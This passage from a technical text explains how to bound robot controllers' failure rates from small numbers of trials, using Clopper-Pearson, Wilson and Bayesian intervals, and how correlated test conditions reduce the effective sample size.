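With its safety filter on, the humanoid tested by Compton and colleagues made ten crossings among the hanging tubes without a collision. The formula gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9 percent, so a robot that hits a tube on one crossing in four could still have produced this result. The bound covers new start and goal points among the same tubes, and it assumes that the ten tested pairs resemble a random draw. Compton and colleagues say only that they selected ten. The filtered runs past the ladders give the same bound for crossings among those ladders.

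The robot may well collide far less often than the bound, which is an upper limit on the collision rate rather than an estimate of it. Its filter works directly from the laser points, which gives some reason to expect a lower rate, but ten crossings are too few to demonstrate one.

A controller that collides on 15 percent of crossings has a 19.7 percent chance (0.85¹⁰) of completing ten crossings without a collision. If five research groups each built such a controller and tested it on ten crossings, on average one of them could report no collisions.

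### Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the evaluator finds the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5 percent chance, and rejects any higher rate. This rate is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and the zero-failure formula is the case *k* = 0. Most statistics software and spreadsheets can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

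*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this bound for buyers who receive a controller as a sealed program. The buyer sets a tolerable failure rate and accepts the controller only if the upper bound is no higher. A run that misses its goal also counts as a failure, because otherwise a controller could score well on safety by ending every run immediately. GS and colleagues keep the trials independent by starting each simulated run from a newly drawn state with new random noise. Hardware trials need more care because a draining battery or a knocked sensor affects later runs.

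A Clopper-Pearson interval can also be two-sided, with a 2.5 percent risk of error at each end, so two correct reports can give different bounds for the same results. *Physical AI* gives 83.2 percent as the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which puts the failure rate below 16.8 percent. The one-sided bound for the same trials is 13.9 percent. A safety claim usually concerns only the upper limit on the failure rate, so the one-sided bound fits it better. Supporting a 5 percent claim takes 72 trials without a failure using the two-sided interval, and 59 using the one-sided bound.

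Many papers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. With an observed rate *p̂*, it runs from *p̂* − *m* to *p̂* + *m*, where

*m* = 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

If the robot never fails, *p̂* and *m* are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the failure rate were known with certainty. The result is the same after ten trials as after ten thousand. The formula is unreliable here because it estimates the spread of the results from the observed failure rate, and results with no failures have no spread.

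The interval is also unreliable when the rate is close to zero or 100 percent. For ten simulated runs per task, *RoboLab* gives margins of about ±30 percentage points at a success rate of 50 percent and ±19 at 90 percent, which would put the upper end of the second interval at 109 percent. With 100 runs, the margins shrink to about ±10 and ±6 points, and the approximation causes much less trouble. Abuelsamen also recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a single rate, because the margin is then at most ten points. That is precise enough to describe how well a robot arm stacks cups, but not to support a claim that a cart hits people on fewer than 1 percent of trips.

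The Wilson interval repairs most of this. For each candidate rate, it works out the spread that the candidate itself would produce, and keeps the candidates that fit the data. The ends of the interval are

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent. An appendix to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on using language models to set up robot training, lists the result for every possible score out of ten. No successes in ten gives an interval from 0 to 28 percent, and nine in ten gives 60 to 98 percent, safely below 100. The unfiltered and filtered humanoid runs compare as follows:

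| Collisions in ten crossings | One-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound | Two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval | Two-sided Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every filtered environment) | 26% | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| 2 (ladders, no filter) | 51% | 3–56% | 6–51% |
| 4 (hanging tubes, no filter) | 70% | 12–74% | 17–69% |

Wilson intervals are narrower because they are designed to contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time on average over the possible true rates, and at some rates they contain it less often. For example, the one-sided Wilson bound after ten clean trials is 21 percent. A controller with a true failure rate of 22 percent produces ten clean trials 8 percent of the time, so the bound is too low in 8 percent of evaluations instead of the intended 5 percent. A Clopper-Pearson bound is never wrong more often than its stated risk, so it is the better choice for a safety claim.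 Wilson intervals are fine for describing results.

Either interval is much better than a bare percentage. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid control, gives Wilson intervals for ten real-robot runs per method and task. One controller, ACT, completed 0, 10 or 30 percent of its runs depending on the task, and the corresponding intervals were 0 to 28, 2 to 40 and 11 to 60 percent. *HAF-VLA* warns against treating the intervals as evidence of significant differences.

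### The builder's risk

The calculations so far limit the buyer's risk of accepting a bad controller. The builder faces the opposite risk, that a good controller will fail the test by chance. Suppose the claim is a failure rate under 5 percent and the plan is 59 trials with no failures allowed. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the limit, would pass with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or only 55 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate below about 0.18 percent.

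A zero-failure plan needs the fewest trials to support a given claim, but even a good controller is rejected if it fails once. Plans that allow some failures need more trials but are less likely to reject a good controller. Each of the four plans below passes a controller with a true failure rate of 5 percent no more than 5 percent of the time.

| Plan | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
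|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no failures | 30% | 55% |
| 93 trials, at most 1 failure | 44% | 76% |
| 124 trials, at most 2 failures | 55% | 87% |
| 153 trials, at most 3 failures | 63% | 93% |

Choosing a plan requires two failure rates. The buyer names the rate that the test must catch, here 5 percent, and the builder names the rate that the controller probably achieves, perhaps from simulation. The evaluator then works down the table until the builder's chance of passing is acceptable. If the builder expects a rate of 1 percent and wants at least a 90 percent chance of passing, the test needs 153 trials with up to three failures allowed. If the builder expects 2 percent, the test needs 311 trials with up to nine failures allowed, because 2 percent is harder to distinguish from 5. A builder who can't run that many trials could improve the controller first or settle for a weaker claim.

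A failed test therefore doesn't prove a controller unsafe. But if the builder can run another 59 trials with the same controller after failing, a controller with a true failure rate of 5 percent has a 9.5 percent chance of passing at least one of the two tests, about twice the risk that the buyer agreed to. If the parties want to allow a second attempt, they should include it in the plan and make each attempt stricter.

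### Why the count has to be fixed in advance

An evaluator can invalidate the guarantee without restarting the test, by extending it after each failure. Suppose the evaluator plans 59 clean trials and the cart touches a trolley on trial 40. The evaluator sees from the table that 93 trials with one failure would support the same claim, and carries on. A second failure extends the test to 124 trials, and a third to 153. Each plan is valid if the evaluator chooses it beforehand, but using them in sequence gives a controller with a true failure rate of 5 percent four chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 4.8 percent to 10.6 percent.

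The bound assumes that the number of trials did not depend on the results. If good results end the test and bad results prolong it, the final count depends partly on luck. Under a zero-failure plan, stopping at the first collision saves money without changing the verdict. The evaluator should then report that the controller failed the plan. If the collision came on trial 40, the report should not present the result as 1 failure in 40 planned trials.

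Evaluators who want to look at results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to hold simultaneously at every possible stopping point. Abuelsamen advises reporting a confidence sequence whenever a test stops early, and never reporting an ordinary fixed-count interval beside it. The later section on comparing controllers describes sequential tests of this kind.

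### A tighter bound, tested on a robot arm

The Clopper-Pearson method guarantees its stated confidence level by being overcautious. If a controller's true failure rate is 20 percent, the 95 percent upper bound from ten trials is always above the true rate, because even zero failures gives a bound of 25.9 percent. The bound is therefore correct every time, rather than the required 95 percent of the time, but it is higher than necessary. This happens because the number of failures must be a whole number, so the bound can take only a few values.

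Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, revive a little-used statistical method that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound. The count can then fall between whole numbers, which makes the bound correct in exactly 95 percent of evaluations. No other valid bound underestimates the success rate by less on average, and the advantage over Clopper-Pearson is greatest when there are few trials.

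The remedy makes the bound depend on a random draw. After ten clean trials, a draw of 0 gives the Clopper-Pearson bound of 25.9 percent, and a draw of 0.5 gives 20.6 percent. Any draw above 0.95 gives an upper bound of zero, so one evaluator in twenty with ten clean trials would report that the robot never fails. The errors balance over many evaluations, but that report would be hard to defend to a hospital. Two evaluators with identical results would also publish different bounds, and an unscrupulous one could keep drawing until the bound was low. For a single public safety claim, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound seems the better choice.

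Both bounds assume that the trials are independent, meaning that no trial's outcome affects another's, and identically distributed, meaning that every trial comes from the same population. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first run. They give the example of a test that runs into sunset, where the lighting changes and the later trials no longer measure the same thing as the earlier ones.

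Their hardware experiment used a robot arm that had learned, from human demonstrations, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with no other objects on the table. The researchers then tested the arm in two out-of-distribution settings. In one they added another red object, which they expected to confuse the controller, and in the other they added only objects that weren't red. The arm succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with the extra red object and in 38 of 50 without it. With 95 percent confidence, the lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5 and 64.1 percent, respectively. A user who needs 60 percent success could accept the arm among objects of other colours, but not beside another red one. Without the extra red object, the upper bound on the failure rate was 35.9 percent, although the arm failed in 24 percent of those trials.

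The researchers' simulations suggest that guessing how the arm would do in other settings would be unwise. They took controllers for five simulated tasks and changed only colours. Performance was much worse in two tasks when the handled object had a new colour but changed little in others, for no obvious reason. The simulations also let them check the method, because they could run each controller 1,000 times to find its true success rate. They then computed 100 bounds per task, each from 40 runs. Between 90 and 97 of the bounds for each task were correct, close to the 95 that the theory predicts.

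Reporting several bounds together raises the risk that at least one is wrong. To compare two controllers from someone else's published results, Vincent and colleagues computed a 97.5 percent bound for each, so that both would hold together with 95 percent confidence. For the humanoid, the same adjustment raises the limits for the ladders and the hanging tubes from 25.9 to 31 percent each.

### Bayesian intervals

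A confidence bound describes how often a method errs over many evaluations. Most people would prefer a statement about the controller being tested, such as "there is a 95 percent probability that its failure rate is below 24 percent". Bayesian statistics can provide one, but the evaluator must first state a prior, which is how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The results then update the prior into a posterior, which is how plausible each rate is after the test.

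*Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot controllers, uses a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible before testing. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses *n* − *k* as the second parameter, so the Bayesian limit equals the Clopper-Pearson bound with one extra trial without a failure. After ten trials without a failure, the Bayesian limit is 23.8 percent, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound after eleven.

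Other priors make much more difference. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. An evaluator may also believe that a long record in simulation is worth 98 clean trials on hardware, and choose a prior that counts those trials as already done.

| Starting point | Upper limit after 10 clean trials | Upper limit after 299 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (Clopper-Pearson) | 25.9% | 1.0% |
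| Uniform prior | 23.8% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Prior worth 98 clean trials | 2.7% | 0.8% |

The prior based on simulation gives a limit of 3.0 percent before the robot has moved, and ten clean trials lower it only to 2.7. That limit depends almost entirely on how much weight the prior gives to simulated trials. The weight may be justified, but the evaluator has to argue for it separately, and a sceptical buyer can reject it. After 299 clean trials, the four limits are close together because the hardware results outweigh every prior in the table. With small samples, a report should state the prior and show the limit under at least one less favourable prior.

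The posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped, which some statisticians consider a strong argument for the Bayesian approach. But a buyer is still at risk if the evaluator can keep testing and accept the controller as soon as the posterior looks good enough, because bad controllers will pass more often than they would if the number of tests were fixed in advance.

Bayesian intervals also assume that trials are independent. *Memory Without Curation* pools the results of several tasks into a single posterior for each benchmark, and notes that pooling treats outcomes from different tasks as interchangeable. A robot that succeeds in all ten trials of one task and fails in all ten of another gets the same posterior, centred on 50 percent, as a robot that succeeds in half the trials of each.

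## Why new conditions count for more than repeated trials

With its safety filter on, the humanoid crossed the room ten times past the ladders and ten times among the hanging tubes, and hit nothing. If those were 20 independent trials, the zero-failure formula would put the upper bound on its collision rate at 13.9 percent. But Compton and colleagues built only two arrangements of unfamiliar obstacles, and two conditions without a collision give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 77.6 percent.

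The two bounds answer different questions. The 13.9 percent applies to a robot that will keep crossing rooms with these same two arrangements in them, meeting each equally often. It assumes that every crossing has a freshly drawn start and goal. The 77.6 percent is about arrangements that the robot hasn't met. It treats each arrangement as one draw from a population of unfamiliar arrangements, and limits the share of that population in which the robot would hit something at least once in ten crossings. If that share were 75 percent, two randomly drawn arrangements would still both come out clean 6 percent of the time. (Strictly, even this bound needs a random draw, and the researchers chose the ladders and tubes by hand.)

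If the robot still had no failures, running each arrangement 50 times instead of 10 would lower the first bound to 3 percent, but the second would remain at 77.6 percent. Lowering the second bound to 13.9 percent would take 20 arrangements.

The starting points complicate the first count because each of the ten start and goal pairs appears with every obstacle arrangement. A route that hugs the wall, for example, may be easy among both ladders and tubes. If the route alone determined whether the robot collided, the 20 crossings would give only as much information as ten, and the bound would rise to 25.9 percent. There is weak evidence that routes matter. Compton and colleagues plotted four of the ten trials in each environment and report that the plots include every collision. If they plotted the same four routes each time, both of the unfiltered robot's collisions with the ladders happened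 on routes where it also hit a tube. That would happen by chance 13 percent of the time if the route made no difference.

### Effective sample size

Most tests fall between the extremes of treating all trials as independent and counting only conditions. Where a test falls depends on the within-condition correlation, *r*, which measures how much more alike two trials in the same condition are than two trials in different conditions. At *r* = 0 the condition makes no difference, so ten runs past one drip stand are as informative as ten runs past ten different obstacles. At *r* = 1 every run past the drip stand ends the same way, so repeats add no information.

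To compute *r*, give each condition its own failure rate. Let *p* be the average of these rates over the population, and σ² their variance. Then

*r* = σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the linen cart never touches anything in 80 percent of corridors and touches something on half of its trips through the other 20 percent. Its average failure rate is 10 percent, σ² is 0.04, and *r* is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

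Now take *k* conditions with *m* trials in each, and write *v* for *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single trial. The *m* trials in one condition contribute *mv* to the variance of their total. Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of trials adds a covariance of *rv*, which brings the sum to *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Different conditions are independent, so the average of all *km* trials has variance *v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*km*. The average of *n* independent trials has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

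*n*(effective) = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

As *m* grows, this approaches *k*/*r* and never exceeds it. With two arrangements and *r* = 0.3, the limit is about 6.7, so any number of walks past the same ladders and tubes would be worth fewer than seven independent trials.

| Design | Trials | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arrangements, 10 trials each | 20 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
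| 20 objects, 5 trials each | 100 | 71 | 56 | 33 |
| 100 objects, 1 trial each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 scenarios, 50 trials each | 1,600 | 271 | 148 | 63 |

The last row is SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to a robot arm's tasks. Each of its 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle along the path on which the arm carries that object, which makes 32 scenarios. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a safety filter similar to the humanoid's, and ran 50 episodes in each scenario. If *r* is 0.5, 100 scenarios with one episode each would support a claim about new scenarios better than those 1,600 episodes do.

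### How large the correlation is in robot data

Robot papers rarely report *r*, but some publish enough detail for a rough estimate. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another safety filter's collision rates on SafeLIBERO for eight groups of four static-obstacle scenarios, with 200 episodes per group. The rates ranged from 6.5 to 45.5 percent, far more than chance would produce with that many episodes. If the four scenarios within each group were equally hard, *r* would be about 0.10, and the 1,600 episodes would give about as much information as 260 independent trials. If the scenarios had been grouped at random, averaging within groups would have hidden three-quarters of the variance between scenarios. In that case *r* would be about 0.42, and the episodes would give about as much information as 74 independent trials.

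The filter from Wilkinson and colleagues performed more evenly, avoiding collisions in 87 to 94 percent of episodes across the benchmark's four suites. The same calculation gives an *r* between 0.01 and 0.11. Four suites are too few for a firm figure, but the comparison suggests that *r* depends on the controller and the filter as well as the conditions, so an evaluator can't reuse one value for every system tested on a benchmark. Wilkinson and colleagues report an overall avoidance rate of 91.2 percent, with a margin of 1.4 points calculated as if all episodes were independent. For a claim about new scenarios of the same sort, the margin would grow to between 1.8 and 3.5 points.

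Some tests on real robots show much higher correlations. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports five trials of a robot arm in each of ten start and goal configurations with a cup, the same ten with a box, and seven with drawers. Outcomes within each configuration were highly consistent, and the paper concludes that the overall success rates reflect how hard the configurations are rather than randomness in the arm's execution. That means *r* is close to 1. At *r* = 0.9, the 50 trials with the cup give about as much information as 11 independent trials. The paper computes its confidence intervals from all 50, which is fine for those ten configurations but makes the intervals too narrow for new ones. For example, 30 successes in 50 trials give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 45 to 74 percent, while 6 in 10 give 26 to 88 percent.

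A single factor can produce such a correlation. *ROBOGATE* (2026) simulated a robot arm picking up objects of varying mass and friction. The arm succeeded less than 10 percent of the time with the most slippery objects and more than 70 percent of the time with the grippiest. Repeated trials with the same object have the same friction, so their results are correlated. If the arm succeeded 10 percent of the time with half the objects in a population and 70 percent of the time with the other half, *r* would be 0.38.

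*r* tends to be lower when conditions are defined broadly. *EffectWAM* (2026) tests a robot-arm controller in simulation on 40 tasks with randomised scenes, and the controller's success rates ranged from 38 to 99 percent across tasks. If each task counts as one condition, *r* is only about 0.13, because each task's success rate averages over many scenes. Two runs in the same scene would presumably be more alike.

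Small samples also inflate *r* unless the evaluator subtracts the variance due to chance. *Boosting Robotic Manipulation Generalization with Minimal Costly Data* (2025) includes success rates for ten objects, from 35 percent for a toy mouse to 80 percent for a can. Almost all the rates are multiples of five, which suggests 20 trials per object. If so, chance accounts for about two-fifths of the variance between these rates, and *r* is about 0.07 after subtracting it.

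These estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so a planner without pilot data should try several values. I expect the higher values to be more realistic for repeated runs past the same physical obstacle.

### When no trial fails

The filtered humanoid never collided, so its results contain no information about *r*. The formula divides the variance between conditions by *p*(1 − *p*), and both estimates are zero when there are no failures.

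This is a serious problem because the strength of the evidence from a clean record depends heavily on *r*. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 randomly drawn conditions five times each without a failure, and consider two controllers that both fail on 3 percent of trials overall. The first fails 3 percent of the time in every condition, so it would produce this record with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 percent. The second always fails in 3 percent of conditions and never in the rest, so it would produce the record with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. The evaluator can just about rule out the first controller but can't rule out the second, and can't tell from the record which kind is being tested.

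The safe approach is to count conditions instead of trials. A robot is no more likely to get through five trials in a condition without failing than through one, so the probability of no failures in a random condition is at most 1 − *p*, whatever *r* is. For *k* conditions the probability is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the zero-failure formula with *n* = *k* gives a valid bound. For 20 conditions, that bound is 13.9 percent. The 3 percent bound from treating all 100 trials as independent holds only if *r* is zero.

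An evaluator who finds this too cautious can estimate *r* from a measurement that varies even in clean runs, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle. If runs past the same obstacle have similar clearances, the trials are probably correlated. Clearance is an imperfect substitute, though, because a robot may keep a steady 40 cm from everything its scanner detects and still walk into a glass door. The estimate can also come from an earlier version of the controller that did fail, although the change that stopped the failures may also have changed which conditions are hard. The report should show the bound for more than one value of *r*. For the same 100 clean trials, putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of roughly 5 percent at *r* = 0.2 and 9 percent at *r* = 0.5.

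### A claim with two levels

An average failure rate can hide whether failures are concentrated in particular conditions, which is what a hospital most wants to know. A cart that touches something on 2 percent of trips may do so anywhere, or it may hit one kind of equipment every time. To separate these cases, an evaluation can define a condition as dangerous if the robot fails on a fraction *d* or more of its trials there, and then claim that at most a share *q* of conditions are dangerous.

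A dangerous condition gets through *m* trials without a failure with probability at most (1 − *d*)^*m*. A random condition is dangerous with probability *q*, so it passes with probability at most 1 − *q*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*). Raising this to the power *k*, setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the largest share of dangerous conditions that a clean test leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

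*q* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)) / (1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*).

The top line is the zero-failure bound for *k* conditions. The bottom line is the chance that *m* trials expose a dangerous condition once the evaluator has drawn it. Here are five ways to spend 100 clean trials:

| Conditions × trials each | Share that could fail on 10% of trials or more | Share that could fail on 20% or more | Share that could fail on 50% or more |
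|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| 50 × 2 | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| 20 × 5 | 34% | 21% | 14% |
| 10 × 10 | 40% | 29% | 26% |
| 5 × 20 | 51% | 46% | 45% |

For a fixed number of trials, testing more conditions always supports a stronger claim, but how much stronger varies. Going from 20 conditions to 100 barely helps rule out conditions in which the robot fails one time in ten, because a single trial in such a condition usually shows no failure. For conditions in which the robot fails half the time, the largest share that the evaluation can't rule out falls from 14 percent to 6 percent.

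The filtered humanoid made ten crossings in each of two arrangements without a collision. It could still collide in at least one crossing in five in up to 87 percent of arrangements. For a collision rate of at least one in ten, the formula gives 119 percent, so the test sets no limit on the share of such arrangements.

### Splitting a budget

If new conditions took no effort to set up, an evaluator would run one trial in each and never repeat any. In simulation they take almost none. *SceneSmith* (2026), a system that generates indoor scenes, tests two robot controllers in 100 generated scenes, running each controller once per scene. In a real corridor, someone has to find a stepladder, carry it in and set it up, so it makes sense to run the robot past it more than once.

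Let a new condition cost *c* to set up and each trial cost *t*. Then *k* conditions with *m* trials each cost *k*(*c* + *mt*). The variance of the estimated failure rate is proportional to (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*)/*k*. For a fixed budget, *k* is the budget divided by (*c* + *mt*), so the evaluator should choose *m* to minimise

(*c* + *mt*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*).

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on *m*. One is *mtr*, which grows with *m*, and the other is *c*(1 − *r*)/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

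*m* = √( (*c*/*t*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* ).

Suppose a new obstacle takes ten minutes to set up, a trial takes one minute and *r* is 0.3. Then *m* is √(10 × 0.7/0.3) = 4.8, or about five trials per obstacle. In five hours, the choices compare like this:

| Trials per obstacle | Obstacles | Total trials | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 45 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 41 |
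| 20 | 10 | 200 | 30 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 16 |

The plan with the most trials is the least useful. Small departures from the optimal number of trials per condition make little difference, which helps because the evaluator has to guess *r* beforehand. The rule gives nine or ten trials if *r* is 0.1 and two or three if it is 0.6. Five is a reasonable compromise at this cost ratio.

The rule is meant to give the most precise estimate of an average rate, and the answer changes for other goals. An evaluator who expects no failures and wants the cautious bound from the previous section should run one trial in each of 27 conditions, which gives a bound of 10.5 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for 20 conditions. But *r* can't be estimated without repeats, so it's worth repeating at least some of the conditions.

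### Twenty objects or ninety-three

Abuelsamen proposes screening a robot hand's controller on 20 unseen objects, with five trials each, and testing about 93 objects to claim a success rate over a population of objects to within ten percentage points. The report should list the objects, give a success rate for each, and state the number of trials per object.

Both counts come from the Wilson interval, with *n* as the number of objects. The interval is widest when half the trials succeed, and its half-width, or margin, at 95 percent confidence is then 0.98/√(*n* + 3.84). A margin of 15 points requires 39 objects, 10 points requires 93, and 5 points requires 381. With 20 objects, the margin is almost exactly 20 points.

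Abuelsamen admits that this treats each object as a single success or failure, even though each is tried five times, and describes the result as the right order of magnitude. The approximation is cautious because it in effect assumes *r* = 1, so that repeats with an object add nothing. At *r* = 0.5, the 20 objects with five trials each are equivalent to 33 independent trials, and the margin is about 16 points. At *r* = 0.2, the margin is about 13 points. With five trials per object, a ten-point margin would take 56 objects at *r* = 0.5 and 34 at *r* = 0.2. An evaluator who has measured *r* can therefore justify using fewer than Abuelsamen's 93 objects, but one who hasn't should probably keep to 93.

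Of the 39 surveyed papers that give a number of unseen objects, seven report at least 93. Their counts range from 225 to 503,409, though the largest is practical only in simulation. Nobody has yet run the full protocol, and its numbers come from calculations, not from experience with robot hands. A safety claim may need more than 93 objects, since testing 93 without a failure gives a cautious upper bound of 3.2 percent on the failure rate.

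### Fixed and sampled conditions

Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on how people process words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). A researcher might ask 50 students to read a list of nouns and a list of verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs. The statistical test treated the students as a sample from a larger population, but not the words. If the chosen verbs happened to be a little longer or rarer than the nouns, testing another 500 students would confirm the difference between those two lists without adding support for the conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Clark proposed treating the words as a sample too, so that a result had to hold across words as well as people.

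In a robot test, the obstacles correspond to the words and the repeated runs to the students. Statisticians call a set of conditions fixed when the claim is only about those conditions, and random when they stand for a larger population. The same conditions can therefore be fixed for one claim and random for another. SceneSmith's 100 scenes, for instance, came from four tasks. For a claim about new scenes of the same tasks, the number of conditions is 100, but for a claim about new tasks it is four. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had language models control robot arms in 252 simulated episodes, six on each of 42 tasks. For a claim about tasks of that kind, the test has 42 conditions, which is fairly broad.

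The survey *Physical AI* extends the principle to other sources of variation. Repeated trials capture variation in how one controller performs, and retraining the controller from different random seeds captures variation in training. Scenes, robots, sites and operators each add further variation. A company that tests one robot in 100 corridors learns how that robot handles new corridors, but not how another robot of the same model would perform.

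Testers of language models have recently taken up the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Executive Gov, a news site covering the US government, summarises the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations. NIST observes that evaluators often report the plain average of the question scores without making clear which they mean.

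Keller and colleagues compare that average with a generalised linear mixed model. For a robot test, the simplest version is

log( *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) ) = β + *u*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in condition *i*, β sets the overall level, and *u*ᵢ is that condition's own deviation, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution. Fitting the model yields an estimate of how widely conditions vary, along with one of how hard each condition is. Defence testers use models of this type for trials that run over several days. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, giving each day its own deviation accounts for day-to-day differences while letting the results generalise beyond the few days of testing.

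Robotics researchers have begun to do the same. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) checks its main comparison of robots by fitting a mixed model to single trials, with one random deviation for each random seed and another for each task within a seed. The benchmark can also estimate the variances separately for each class of task, because opening a recessed bottom drawer isn't comparable to reaching an open shelf at chest height.

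No model can turn hand-picked conditions into a random sample, though, however well it describes how much they vary.

### When repeats matter more

Sometimes the tested conditions are the only ones the robot will ever face. A factory arm may take parts from the same two bins, which are bolted to the floor, for its entire working life. Once an evaluator has tested both bins, the only uncertainty is how often the arm fails at each. Another thousand runs would reduce that uncertainty, while testing a third bin would waste time.

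When a claim covers only the tested conditions, correlated trials give a more precise estimate than the same number of independent ones. An average over randomly drawn conditions varies partly because the draw may include too many hard ones. Testing every condition equally often removes that variation, and the variance falls to *v*(1 − *r*)/*km*. At *r* = 0.5, the 100 trials with 20 objects are as precise as 33 independent trials for a claim about new objects, and as precise as 200 for a claim about those 20.

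In many real cases, the set of conditions is finite and the evaluator tests much of it but not all. Suppose a hospital has 25 corridors and the evaluator tests 20, chosen at random. Because only five of the 25 remain untested, the variance from the choice of corridors is a fifth of what it would be if the number of corridors were unlimited. But the contents of a corridor change from day to day, so an evaluator who counts 25 conditions is assuming that the corridor itself matters more than what is in it.

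Developers comparing two versions of a controller also have good reason to keep the test conditions the same. *JustRUA* (2026), a study in which GPT-6 controls robots, found that scores from a single layout per task were unstable, since one near-miss could move a task's score by 50 points or more. The study kept all 42 tasks and ran extra episodes only on the 23 whose scores had varied most. These 111 episodes gave steadier totals than running every task three times, which takes 126. The study tested every version of the system on the same layouts because layouts differ noticeably in difficulty. It describes the set as a tool for comparing designs, not as a substitute for the full evaluation.

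The same defence applies to the narrow margins of error that Wilkinson and colleagues report. They were comparing filters on one benchmark, and for those 32 scenarios the margins are adequate, perhaps even a little wide. The margins are too narrow only if a reader takes 91.2 percent as the avoidance rate in scenarios outside the benchmark.

### When one run affects the next

The formula for effective sample size assumes that any two trials in the same condition are equally correlated and that trials in different conditions are independent. Both assumptions fail if one trial changes the circumstances of later trials.

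Testers can repeat the same few conditions without meaning to. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a project that tests controllers on real robots at large scale, reports that the measured success rate can swing from 0 to 100 percent with the same props, task and controller, partly because of how people reset the scene. Testers who had watched earlier runs placed the objects in a seemingly random way, but where the robot was likely to do well. Testers who didn't know the controller sometimes happened on a position where it did well, or one where it always failed, and stayed near it. In either case, 20 runs may test only one or two positions. Adding runs doesn't help, because the same tester will place the objects for those too.

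RoboChallenge has testers move the objects until the camera's view matches a stored image. This prevents testers from choosing the positions themselves, but the results cover only the stored positions. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about new positions can draw them at random before the first run and have the tester follow the list.

Trials depend on each other more strongly when the workplace is never reset between them. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory jobs, such as loading totes onto a conveyor, in which each job starts from the state the last one left. If jobs were independent, a controller that completes 95 percent of them would complete 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time, and one that completes 99 percent would do so 82 percent of the time. But a dropped tote may block the next three jobs, so failures come in clusters. Holiday Robotics groups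 its runs by scene variant, meaning one version of the workplace and its objects, so a shift of 1,000 jobs in a single variant would count as one condition.

The linen cart has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it pushes a drip stand aside on one trip, the corridor is easier on the next. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as ways robot trials become correlated. The usual precaution is to reset the scene fully and mix the order, so that the five runs past the stepladder don't all happen in the same ten minutes. Mixing means setting up the stepladder several times, which adds work to each trial. If that is too much work, the evaluator should group trials by session in the analysis. Twenty obstacles tested over four days, five a day, may be closer to four conditions than to 20 if the robot was badly calibrated on one of those days.

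### Too few conditions to analyse

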